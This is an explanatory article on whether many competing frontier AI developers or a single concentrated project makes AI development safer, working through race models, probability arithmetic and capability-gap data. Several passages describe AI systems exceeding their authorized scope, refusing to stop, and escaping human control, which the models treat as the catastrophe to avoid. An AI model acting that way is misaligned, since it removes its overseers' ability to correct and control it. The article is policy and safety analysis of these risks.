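# Many AI Developers, One Safety Problem: Does Competition or Concentration Make Development Safer?

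## Several developers, one safety problem

A frontier developer is a company or project that trains AI systems at or near the highest capability yet reached. The American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (through Google DeepMind), Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, and the nearest Chinese followers include Alibaba, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek. All of them build large language models, increasingly as agents that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Each developer has to keep its systems under control, and they do much of that work separately while competing for customers, staff and chips.

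People who work on AI risk disagree about whether having several developers is safer than the alternatives. More developers means more attempts to solve the safety problem but also more chances of an accident, and rivalry may change how carefully each developer works. The answer depends partly on how far apart the developers are, because a company with a longer lead can delay for longer without being overtaken.

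### How close the developers are

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table lists each developer's highest-scoring model in mid-June 2026.

| Developer | Country | Model | Released (2026) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | US | GPT-5.5 Pro | April | 161.3 |
| Anthropic | US | Claude Fable 5 | June | 161.0 |
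| Google DeepMind | US | Gemini 3.1 Pro | February | 155.1 |
| Meta | US | Muse Spark | April | 154.6 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen3.7-Max | May | 153.2 |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.2 | June | 152.7 |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K2.6 | April | 151.4 |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April | 149.7 |
| xAI | US | Grok 4.3 Beta | April | 148.9 |

OpenAI and Anthropic were effectively tied, since the confidence interval around each of their scores is more than ten points wide. By September both had released stronger models. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, although Fable led 167 to 164 on software engineering. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024. At that rate, the two-point gap equals roughly seven weeks of progress, and the six-point gap between OpenAI and Google in June equals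 roughly five months.

GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. From February 2024 to June 2026, Epoch AI counts 17 successive leading models, which held first place for a median of about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 held it longest, for 98 days. These figures make the lead look somewhat less stable than it is, because Epoch counts a change whenever a new model scores higher, even if the increase is small or the same company made both models. For example, o1 replaced OpenAI's own o1-mini, and together the two models kept OpenAI in first place for 194 days. Companies still sometimes lead for several months, but none has led for close to a year since GPT-4.

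For China, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model on each day and measures how long ago the leading American model was no better. On data from 2023 to the end of 2025 the gap averaged seven months, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. More recent estimates fall in the same region:

- Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models (those whose developers publish the trained parameters, so that anyone can run or modify them) have trailed closed ones by four months on average. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, so this is a fair proxy for the national gap.
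- The UK's AI Security Institute, as NDTV reports, finds that leading Chinese open-weight models perform about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier, against a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025.
- ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from December 2026, settles on six to seven months by release date. It adds about two more because American companies often keep their strongest models in-house for months, whereas Chinese ones tend to release theirs quickly.

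*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who similarly describes American frontier companies as rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

Chinese developers' progress depends partly on American work. ChinaTalk estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow that work closely. They follow it mainly through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The current gap is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if the leading American developers slowed down, because Chinese developers would have less to copy.

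### The problem they share

The safety problem has three main parts. A developer must keep a capable system within its authorized scope. For example, an agent assigned to test the security of one server should not attack a second, and it should stop when told to. The developer must also prevent misuse, for instance by a customer who wants help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Finally, it must protect the model's weights, the trained parameters that make up the system, because a thief who copies them can remove any safeguards the developer added.

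Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, gave an early account of what a company must do to develop AI safely. A safe system reliably works as intended, and a secure one has limited potential for misuse or subversion. To build such systems, a company has to test them during development and be willing to delay a release or abandon a project that falls short. This takes money and time that could have gone into building a less constrained system sooner. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, ties the risk of losing control to similar choices: how carefully a developer trains a model, how well it can examine the model's inner workings, and whether it will hold the model back when something looks wrong.

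So many companies face these difficulties at the same time because they use similar methods. All train very large neural networks on very large amounts of data, then improve them with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks. According to ChinaTalk, vendors often sell the newest practice tasks and specialized datasets to frontier laboratories at a premium, then sell them more widely and far more cheaply some months later.

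Chinese and Western developers also use some of the same chips. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips when they can get them, and its *Our latest work* gives a median estimate that smuggled chips provide roughly a third of China's total computing power. But they have very different amounts of computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined.

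People and ideas also move between the companies. Amodei worked under Sam Altman at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic, and he describes recruiting candidates who had offers from competitors. Researchers read one another's publications, and some ideas spread from San Francisco house parties, according to ChinaTalk.

All of the developers have commercial reasons to hurry. If the first company to market gains customers or scarce resources that latecomers cannot easily win back, a company that takes time for safety risks losing them to a rival. Askell and colleagues caution that this first-mover advantage may be weak in AI, since followers can learn from the leader's spending and mistakes. They also doubt that the race has an end, and think it may be a perpetual contest to stay ahead, in which a small gap is itself a reason to hurry. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026)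 lists domestic and global competition and the profit motive among the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown, and notes that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic did so on 19 November, raising $81.3 billion according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile review of the company's promises, quotes a warning to investors in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors".

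### Number, speed, effort and control

People who argue about competition often treat four things as one: the number of developers, their speed, their safety effort (the staff, computing power and time they spend on making serious harm less likely) and who controls the result. These can change independently. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining, the first and usually most expensive stage of training, by at least six weeks for its next model. It had also moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety and security, with more than 100 other staff to follow, UA.News reports. The delay slowed Anthropic and the transfers raised its safety effort, while the number of developers stayed the same.

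An argument for fewer developers is not by itself an argument for slower development, and it doesn't settle who should be in charge. A merger would reduce the number of developers, but two companies that pooled their chips might well go faster than either did before. The number of developers also doesn't determine who has control. A single developer that releases an open-weight model gives it to anyone with enough hardware to run it, and five developers under one strict licensing authority might together have less freedom than one unregulated company.

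### The arithmetic of several attempts

Suppose N developers each try to solve the same safety problem, and each independently succeeds with probability p. All of them fail with probability (1-p)^N, so at least one succeeds with probability 1-(1-p)^N. Likewise, if each developer independently causes a disaster with probability q, at least one does so with probability 1-(1-q)^N.

Adding developers raises both the chance that somebody finds the solution and the chance that somebody causes a disaster. With p = 0.3 and q = 0.02, going from one developer to five raises the first from 30% to about 83% (1-0.7^5) and the second from 2% to about 9.6% (1-0.98^5).

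Independence is a strong assumption for companies with so much in common. If their outcomes are perfectly correlated, all five succeed or fail together, and the chances of at least one success and at least one disaster stay at p and q. For intermediate cases, suppose that a common cause decides all five outcomes together with probability c, and that they are independent otherwise. The chance of at least one success is then cp + (1-c)(1-(1-p)^N), and replacing p with q gives the chance of at least one disaster.

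| | One developer | Five, independent | Five, c = 0.5 | Five, perfectly correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one finds the solution | 30% | 83% | 57% | 30% |
| At least one causes a disaster | 2% | 9.6% | 5.8% | 2% |

Correlation seems to help in the second row, but it changes the kind of disaster as well as its likelihood. If five developers fail independently, a failure at one will almost always leave four sound systems that might help contain the damage. Under perfect correlation, the 2% is the chance that all five fail at once. How similar the laboratories' mistakes are is an empirical question, discussed in a later section.

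The 83% is the chance that at least one developer finds the solution, but that solution helps only if the others learn of it and use it. If nobody shares, all five have it only when all five find it, which happens with probability 0.3^5, or about 0.24%. Suppose instead that once somebody finds it, each developer without it independently adopts it with probability a. The chance that all five end up with the solution is then (p + (1-p)a)^5 - ((1-p)a)^5, where p = 0.3. This is about 60% when a = 0.9, and it reaches 83% only if adoption is certain. Much of the benefit of many attempts therefore depends on publication, licensing, and whether a hurried competitor will install somebody else's safeguard.

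All this describes a single round of the race. Askell and colleagues suggest that the race may be perpetual, in which case each new generation of models would bring the risk back. If five developers each built ten successive models, and each model carried an independent 2% risk of disaster, the probability of at least one disaster would be about 64%.

The formulas also hold p and q fixed as N changes, and much of the dispute is about whether that is right. Spreading a limited supply of researchers over five companies might lower p in each, and rivalry might raise q, as race models predict. If p fell to 0.1 and q rose to 0.05, five independent developers would have a 41% chance of finding the solution and a 23% chance of causing a disaster, which are much worse odds than in the first example.

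### Best shots and weakest links

Economists have more general terms for the two halves of this sum. A public good benefits everyone, whether or not they helped to provide it, and the usual theory measures how much society gets by adding up the contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that contributions often combine differently. For a best-shot good, society gets the largest single contribution. If several teams look for a cure, for example, the best team's result is what counts. For a weakest-link good, society gets the smallest contribution. If each landowner maintains one stretch of a sea wall, the water comes in at the lowest stretch.

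Finding a new safety technique is close to a best-shot good if the finder shares it. Avoiding a disaster that any one developer could cause is close to a weakest-link good, because four careful companies do not make up for a fifth that lets a dangerous system loose. Protecting model weights is partly a weakest-link good too, since a thief who wants a frontier model can target whichever leading company has the weakest security.

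Hirshleifer showed that, compared with the ordinary additive case, underprovision is a worse problem for best-shot goods and a milder one for weakest-link goods. Everyone can leave the work to the leader when only the best effort counts, but when the lowest effort counts, a party that shirks also lowers the total for itself, so it gains less by shirking. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this in laboratory games in which players contributed in turn, and their results strongly confirmed it.

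The weakest-link result is not very reassuring here. A player in such a game suffers the loss caused by its own shirking, whereas a developer bears only part of the harm its system might do to the rest of the world. Under the weakest-link rule, nobody has a reason to be more careful than the least careful participant either, so low effort by everyone can persist as easily as high effort.

Few real cases fit either of Hirshleifer's two types exactly. Cornes (2007) treats them as the extremes of a range that also includes "weaker link" and "better shot" goods, where the lowest or highest contribution counts most but the others still matter. AI safety probably falls between the extremes. A careless developer a year behind the frontier may endanger fewer people than a careless leader. Amodei also expects well-built systems to be among the best defences against badly built ones. If he is right,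 the strongest effort would offset some of the damage from the weakest.

The four views below emphasize different parts of this problem. Supporters of a single project to build the most dangerous systems want to reduce the number of places where a disaster can start and free the builders from the pressure to hurry. Defenders of many independent developers value separate attempts and the chance that one laboratory will catch what another has missed, and they distrust leaving a single body in control. Anthropic's strategy is based on the belief that a careful developer can compete at the frontier and, by succeeding there, lead its rivals to adopt safer practices. Advocates of a shared speed limit would keep the rivals but hold them all to the same pace, so that none falls behind by taking the time that safety requires.

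## The view that more rivals mean less safety

The arithmetic in the previous section gave each developer a fixed chance of causing a disaster. People who fear competition think this chance rises as rivals arrive, because a developer under pressure spends less on precautions or moves faster than it would alone. Most of their case comes from theoretical economic models of races. These models differ in what a developer chooses and what it stands to win, and in some, an extra rival makes the race safer.

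### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the best-known model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c - s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score finishes first. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that ruins everyone.

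A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 - e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum μ determines how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. When μ is large, differences in capability usually decide the race, so a team gains little by dropping its precautions.

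Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research when they wrote, since organizations knew their own resources but not how hard the problem was. All n teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. Consider a team that lowers its safety by a small amount d:

- Its chance of winning rises by d/μ. Winning is worth s and losing is worth (1-e)s, so the difference is es and the expected gain is d × es/μ.
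- With probability 1/n it would have won anyway, and its AI is now more dangerous by d. The expected loss is d/n.

In equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal, so s = μ/(en), or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With e = 1 and μ = 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, which makes the probability of disaster 50%, and five teams choose 0.2, which makes it 80%. Each of the five is less likely to win, so it is less likely to suffer from its own carelessness, but it gains as much as before from lowering its safety level. Only the winner can cause a disaster in this model, so the increase comes entirely from teams choosing to be less safe. If losing teams could also cause accidents, the risk would rise further.

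The equilibrium changes if every team knows everyone's capability. The leader then needs to worry only about the runner-up, whose capability is lower by Δ. If the leader's safety level is s, the runner-up can overtake by setting its own Δ lower, for a payoff of s - Δ, or stay behind for a payoff of (1-e)s. It stays behind as long as s is no higher than Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses s = Δ/e, or complete safety if its lead is large enough, and takes no precautions if the two teams are equally capable.

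In a third case, each team knows only its own capability and chooses s = c/(en - e + 1), so weaker teams take more risk. The table shows the probability of disaster at e = 0.5, calculated with the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, for a race in which capability and safety matter about equally (μ = 1) and one in which capability matters far more (μ = 6).

| What each team knows | Two teams, μ = 1 | Five teams, μ = 1 | Two teams, μ = 6 | Five teams, μ = 6 |
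|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 8.1% | 19% |

When teams know nobody's capability, not even their own, or know everyone's, adding teams raises the risk unless the equilibrium is already complete safety. When each team knows only its own capability, adding teams raises the risk at μ = 1 and lowers it at μ = 6. The risk falls at μ = 6 because only weak teams take risks with safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

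Compared with ignorance, both private and public knowledge usually increase the risk and never reduce it. Public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when both enmity and μ are low, as the columns for μ = 1 show. Today's frontier developers are probably closest to the bottom row, since public benchmarks rank each new model soon after its release.

Taken literally, s = Δ/e implies that two tied leaders would take no precautions. Real companies don't behave that way. Anthropic was roughly level with OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 and still delayed its next pretraining run. The model is more useful for predicting the direction of competitive pressure than its size. Experiments with human players, discussed later, give some idea of how people respond to that pressure. Armstrong and colleagues based their practical advice on the direction alone, suggesting merging teams, sharing discoveries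 and building trust so that losing matters less.

### Why markets do not already prevent this

Other industries also reward speed. Drug companies gain from reaching the market early, yet they do not compete by dropping their safety tests. Askell and colleagues attribute this to the cost of selling dangerous products in an established industry, where customers avoid such products, courts award damages and regulators impose penalties. These pressures limit how far competition can lower safety.

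Askell and colleagues think the minimum level of safety is lower in AI than in other industries. Customers can't judge how dangerous a large neural network is by inspecting it, and developers and regulators may not be able to either. Many of the people at risk are not customers. The paper compares this with a Volkswagen recall in 2018, when a possible brake fault in over 8,000 cars endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the cars' buyers. An AI disaster could likewise harm a large part of society. A company also can't pay more in damages than it has, so the worst outcomes have too little influence on its decisions.

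Rivalry gives companies another reason to spend less on safety. A company spends on safety until the next dollar would earn more elsewhere. A race raises the return on speed, so the company stops sooner. Its rivals can then expect to place lower, so they have a reason to cut safety too. In this race to the bottom, every company cuts its safety effort and none gets further ahead. Askell and colleagues think it could continue until winning is barely worth the effort.

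They call this a collective action problem because the companies would prefer a safer race. A price war is also a collective action problem, but customers benefit from the lower prices, whereas nobody benefits from cuts to safety that leave the order of the race unchanged. The argument doesn't depend on executives being indifferent to harm. Askell and colleagues assume that companies seek only profit in order to study a bad case, but they say they don't find this plausible and expect other motives mostly to favour caution.

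A hazard externality is the part of the danger that a developer ignores because it falls on others. Competition causes only some of it. A developer with rivals ignores the damage that its accident would do to their businesses. If all the developers merged, the resulting monopolist would count that damage as its own, but it would still ignore the damage to everyone else, so it would also be less careful than the public would want.

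### A danger that needs no rivalry

Having more developers can be dangerous even if none of them wants to beat the others. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. When several well-meaning actors share a goal, and any one of them can take a step alone but they judge its consequences differently, the most optimistic actor decides for everyone whether it is taken.

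Suppose that five developers have each built a similar model and are deciding whether to publish the weights, and that publication would do more harm than good. Each developer estimates the net effect with an independent, normally distributed error whose standard deviation equals the true net harm. A single developer would mistake the harm for a benefit about 16% of the time. With five, the chance that at least one makes the mistake and publishes is 1 - 0.84^5, or about 58%. Nobody can recall published weights, so one developer's mistake causes the harm even if the other four judge correctly.

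This problem would remain without commercial pressure, but communication might remove it. If the five developers compared their evidence first, an optimist might notice that four capable colleagues disagreed and doubt its own estimate. The curse is also weaker if the developers tend to make the same mistakes, because their estimates then differ little. It reverses when any one actor can block a step, since the most pessimistic one may then stop a useful release.

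### Racing for a prize with negative value

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how the number of firms affects safety. The firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which makes it more likely to arrive first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe but delays arrival. When more firms share the industry's fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

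The model also has a critical number of firms, below which a firm can expect to gain from building AGI. With more firms than that, building AGI has a negative expected value even for the firm that succeeds, but the firms race anyway. An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose that winning is worth 100 to a firm, that a catastrophe is worth -400, and that AGI brings a catastrophe with probability 30%, whoever builds it. A firm that builds AGI expects 0.7 × 100 - 0.3 × 400 = -50. If a rival builds it instead, the firm faces the same risk of catastrophe without the prize, so it expects -0.3 × 400 = -120. Every firm would be better off if nobody built AGI, but if somebody is going to build it, each firm would rather do so itself.

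Dziuda gives this explanation in the Harris School of Public Policy's account of the work (2026). She and Bueno de Mesquita both teach at the school. The explanation is also consistent with the behavior of executives who warn about AI and ask for regulation while spending billions on building it, which observers often take for hypocrisy. In the model, a firm can sincerely want a rule that binds everyone and still be at a disadvantage if it slows down alone.

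Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on danger depends on how many firms there are. With few firms, some of the extra money and chips goes into safety, and AGI can become less dangerous. Limiting chips in a concentrated industry could therefore make AGI more dangerous. Above the critical number of firms, more resources make AGI more dangerous. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain.

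*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result with a different kind of model, in which firms choose when to invest and when to deploy. In what the paper calls the "suicide region", competition makes firms invest and deploy as fast as possible even though they expect to lose by doing so. The shared danger does not restrain them in the way it is supposed to restrain nuclear powers, because a firm that holds back is still exposed to the risks the others take. By contrast, in a two-firm game by Fudenberg and Koh, which belongs with the case for a shared speed limit, a high enough risk rules out perpetual racing.

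*Strategic Preemption* also finds a role for private liability, even though the worst outcome would leave nobody to sue. It argues that survivable and fatal accidents come from the same failures of control, so a firm that can't tell in advance which kind it might have, and would have to pay for the survivable kind, has a reason to avoid both.

### What a month of delay is worth

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to quantify the pressure on laboratories to hurry. The model covers a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses what share of its computing power to use for capability research. Safety research always gets 5%, and the rest serves customers.

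Safety knowledge accumulates over time, and a year's worth removes almost two thirds of the danger at every later level of capability. Delay therefore helps, but it also means spending more months with whatever dangerous system already exists. Gan measures danger as a cumulative hazard H, where the probability of catastrophe is 1 - exp(-H). The value of a month is how much H falls if every laboratory takes one month longer.

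How large must this value be before one of N evenly matched laboratories accepts the month? It compares the following costs and benefits:

- **Waiting.** Its payoff arrives a month later, which costs it the monthly discount rate, r.
- **Losing ground.** The laboratories compete for a commercial prize, and each month's lead multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by exp(k). A laboratory level with its rivals wins with probability 1/N, and a month's delay lowers this by about k(N-1)/N^2. If the prize makes up a share π of the industry's total value, the loss comes to k(N-1)π/N of the laboratory's expected payoff.
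- **Less danger.** Delay by one laboratory removes only 1/N of the hazard that delay by all of them would remove. It protects the rivals' businesses as well, but the laboratory doesn't count that benefit, which is the hazard externality again.

So the laboratory accepts the month only if the value of a month, divided by N, is at least r + k(N-1)π/N. Multiplying both sides by N gives the hurdle:

Nr + k(N-1)π

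A common rule slows all the laboratories down together. None falls behind the others, and the full reduction in hazard counts, so the hurdle is just r.

Gan's main case has three laboratories, a discount rate of 0.25% a month, a prize worth half of the industry's value, and k = 0.075. With this k, a laboratory one year ahead of two level rivals wins the prize with probability 55%, rather than one third. Discounting and the hazard externality together add 3 × 0.25% = 0.75% to the hurdle, which is the smallest hazard reduction for which a laboratory would accept a month's delay. The contest adds 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 = 7.5%, for a total of about 8.3% a month, 33 times the hurdle under a common rule. When the probability of catastrophe is 75%, a hazard reduction of 8.3% lowers it by about two percentage points. Each rival would therefore refuse a month's delay that lowered the probability by less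 than this, even though all three might gain from delaying together.

| | Hurdle per month | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two rivals | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three rivals | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four rivals | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

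The increase from 53% to 81% comes from harder racing. In Gan's model, the industry is equally dangerous at a given level of research however many laboratories it contains. In an alternative version, each laboratory adds its own fixed amount of danger. Laboratories may then race less hard as their number grows, but the total risk still rises with each added laboratory, from one to five.

The common rule in the last row nearly stops capability research and makes the takeoff last almost six years. Gan also calculates the best rule that delays arrival by no more than 12 months. That rule allows 7.7% of computing power for capability research and leaves a 47% probability of catastrophe, so most of the benefit of the full rule depends on a delay far longer than a year.

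The probability of catastrophe is higher when laboratories race than under the common rule because they compete for the prize and because each ignores some of the hazard that its own research adds. These two forces reinforce each other. If speed no longer improved a laboratory's chance of the prize, the probability would fall from 75% to 12%. If laboratories still competed but each counted all of the hazard its research adds, it would fall to 33%. Competition for the prize therefore accounts for 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule if Gan removes it before the hazard externality, and 39% if Gan removes it after. The average is about 65%.

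#### Restraint, publication and audits

In this model, unilateral restraint achieves much less than a common rule. If one of three laboratories cuts its capability research to the 0.06% that the common rule would require, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57%, a reduction 27% as large as the one from binding all three. A common rule of 10% would reduce the probability by less, and a laboratory that cuts to 10% alone achieves 30% of that smaller reduction.

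Rivals slow down in response to a small act of restraint if the prize is large compared with the rest of each laboratory's value, and speed up if it is small. Gan's main case lies exactly on the boundary between the two, so a small act of restraint brings no response at first. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about commitments. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, competitors in their model slow down when one firm credibly commits to more caution, and all the firms can end up better off.

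If every laboratory published all its capability findings as soon as it had them, they would all work from the same frontier. None could get ahead, so the contest would end. Each laboratory's research would also move everyone forward equally, so when deciding how much research to do, it would weigh the whole hazard against the whole benefit of arriving sooner. The laboratories would then choose the same pace as under the common rule, without anyone imposing it.

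Gan lists three ways real publication falls short of this: a delay in publishing restores some of the head start, laboratories can keep part of their research private, and the findings also reach foreign rivals. The model also considers only one kind of catastrophe, an AI that escapes human control. It therefore leaves out deliberate misuse, which is one of the main reasons for keeping the most dangerous capabilities secret.

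The model also suggests that rivals would partly offset mandatory safety work by speeding up. With 25% of computing power going to safety, three rivals raise their capability research from 50% to 75%, because hurrying is less dangerous in a safer race. The probability of catastrophe falls to 53.6%, while the same safety share under a common rule would bring it to 4.1%. Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six AI and chip companies signed with the president in September 2026. The accord provides for internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight, but sets no limit on speed. In the model, such audits can make the race less dangerous but can't slow it down.

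### How far the results depend on the assumptions

#### Gan's numbers

Gan's paper is a single-author preprint. It takes the 75% risk at full speed, the 18-month takeoff and the three companies from a scenario that the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, used as a worked example. Gan takes responsibility for the result and discloses that Anthropic's Claude helped derive and check the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the text.

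Nobody has measured k, the number that makes the contest so important. Gan assumes that racing laboratories put half of their computing power into capability research, then chooses the k that makes this their best response to one another. The 7.5% is therefore how much the contest would have to contribute if competition explains the laboratories' speed, and it can't be used as evidence that competition does explain it.

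Developers might also be hurrying mainly because they think the risk is low. If a full-speed takeoff carried only a 10% risk, the value of a month at the assumed level of research would be 0.63%. That is less than the 0.75% that discounting and the hazard externality contribute, so laboratories would go faster than assumed even with no prize at stake. If the risk is below about 11.8%, no value of k fits the assumed behaviour. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5% to 10%, but argues that the figure for a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these general estimates.

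Even a moderately lower risk, of 25%, makes the hazard externality a larger problem than the contest. A racing laboratory's hurdle is then 1.7% a month, about seven times the hurdle under a common rule instead of 33 times. A common rule lowers the probability of catastrophe from 25% to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. The contest accounts for 69% of this reduction if Gan removes it before the hazard externality and 20% if Gan removes it afterward, for an average of 44%.

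The calibration also fails for short takeoffs. If the takeoff would last less than about 13 months at full speed, no k makes 50% research an equilibrium. The AI Futures Project's median forecasts run from 9 to 18 months, so a takeoff this short is a real possibility. Each month at a dangerous level of capability is riskier in a short takeoff, and a laboratory can reduce its exposure by getting through that period faster. With k held at 0.075, the laboratories still race, putting 95% of their computing power into capability research in takeoffs of 9 and 12 months, and the probability of catastrophe is 77% and 79% respectively.

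The calibration fails in two more cases, both of which make delay improve safety less. In the first, a year's pause at the start would leave the risk above about 49%, where Gan assumes 40%. In the second, more than about 79% of the danger comes from having powerful systems in use, and the rest from training stronger ones. If safety knowledge did not grow with time at all, delay would only prolong exposure to the danger, and even a common rule would not slow anyone down. All of Gan's conclusions about speed therefore depend on safety researchers making good use of the extra months.

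Gan's model also does not show that rivalry lowers safety effort, because it fixes that effort at 5%. Serving customers earns nothing in the model, and Gan notes that a laboratory free to choose would move computing power from customers to safety. The result is about speed, so evidence that laboratories devote too little effort to safety must come from elsewhere.

#### Fixed resources and the number of rivals

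Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume that firms split a fixed pool of resources. This fits an industry where chips and researchers are scarce and a new company takes them from existing ones. It fits less well if new companies bring in investment that would not otherwise have gone into AI, because total resources then grow with the number of firms. In the model, the effect of extra resources on danger depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number.

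Mattias Polborn, one of the three, had reached a different conclusion about the number of developers a year earlier, in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025). In that paper's model, each developer decides how much to restrict its technology, and there is no pool to divide. Looser restrictions make the technology more competitive, but if any developer loosens them past some unknown threshold, a catastrophe destroys everyone. All the developers end up equally reckless, because one that is more careful than the rest loses ground without making anybody safer. The developer that most wants to win determines how reckless they all are.

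A single developer is safest in this model, and two are the worst case if even the most eager developer values winning less than it fears catastrophe. Adding more rivals then reduces recklessness, because slightly relaxing safety is less likely to decide the winner when there are many competitors. But the threshold is the same for every developer, so extra developers bring no independent chances of an accident. If they did, those chances could outweigh the gain in restraint. The models discussed here agree more about how one developer compares with several than about how two compare with five.

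#### A prize that one winner takes

In all of these models, developers hurry because the winner gets much more than the losers. When Gan makes a head start half as valuable, three rivals put 8% of their computing power into capability research, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%. When a head start is twice as valuable, they put 95% of their computing power into capability research, which is the limit. In Polborn's model, developers drop every restriction if an advantage is decisive enough, even if they value winning far less than they fear catastrophe.

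*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a way of sharing the prize to the race that Armstrong and colleagues described. Under a windfall clause, each firm promises to give away part of any extremely large profits from AI. Suppose the winner gives away half, and each firm regards such a donation as 20% as bad as a disaster. Under the paper's formula, effective enmity then falls to 0.5/(1 - 0.5 × 0.2), or 56% of its original level. If enmity starts at its full level and the leader is ahead by 0.3, the leader's safety level rises from 0.3 to 0.54.

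Firms have the most reason to join when the race is most dangerous, because they then have the most to gain from a calmer one. In the version Bova and colleagues propose, the promises take effect only once every competitor has signed. Enforcement is the weak point, since a company that won the race might be powerful enough to ignore its promise.

The size of the prize in the real industry is uncertain. As the previous section described, Askell and colleagues doubt that AI has a strong first-mover advantage, and the index leader has changed often since 2024. If leaders can't keep their customers for long, winning is worth less than these models assume. But frequent changes of leader also keep the race close, and a close race is more dangerous in the public-information version of the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

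#### Safety that sells

All of these models assume that caution puts a team at a disadvantage in the race, and in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the outcome depends on how large that disadvantage is. In the original, each unit of safety lowers a team's score by one unit. If it lowers the score by only g units, so that the score is c - gs, the equilibrium safety level when nobody knows anyone's capability becomes μ/(eng). With five teams, e = 1 and μ = 1, this is 0.2 when g = 1 and 0.4 when g = 0.5. At g = 0.2, all five teams choose complete safety. If safer systems were also faster to build or easier to sell, g would be negative and rivals would compete to be safe.

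Some safety work probably does pay for itself. A customer who lets an agent work on a company's computers wants it to follow instructions and leave other files alone. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that safety in frontier AI is hard to separate from product quality, so strong competition should produce substantial investment against many kinds of accident. The paper makes an exception for rare catastrophes, where it argues that companies are neglecting forward-looking research. It cites reports of leading developers rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities. Customers can leave a company whose agent is unreliable, but they have little way of knowing which of two companies is more likely to lose control of a future model.

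## The view that one project should build the most dangerous systems

If rivalry makes developers hurry, one answer is to have a single project build the most dangerous systems. Supporters usually want to reserve only general-purpose systems above some level of capability for the project, and would let other companies keep making narrower tools, such as those that read medical scans or detect fraud. They disagree about who should run the project, and some of their designs would leave it with many more rivals than others would.

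### The case for concentration

If a country has only one developer, that developer can stop to test a model without losing customers or staff to a domestic rival. In *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considers this a key advantage of a US government project, but takes no position on whether there should be one. Frontier companies have set levels of danger at which they would pause, but competition makes these commitments hard to keep. Anthropic's policy, for example, let the company lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was overtaking it. A single project could set one threshold without worrying that a domestic rival would overtake it.

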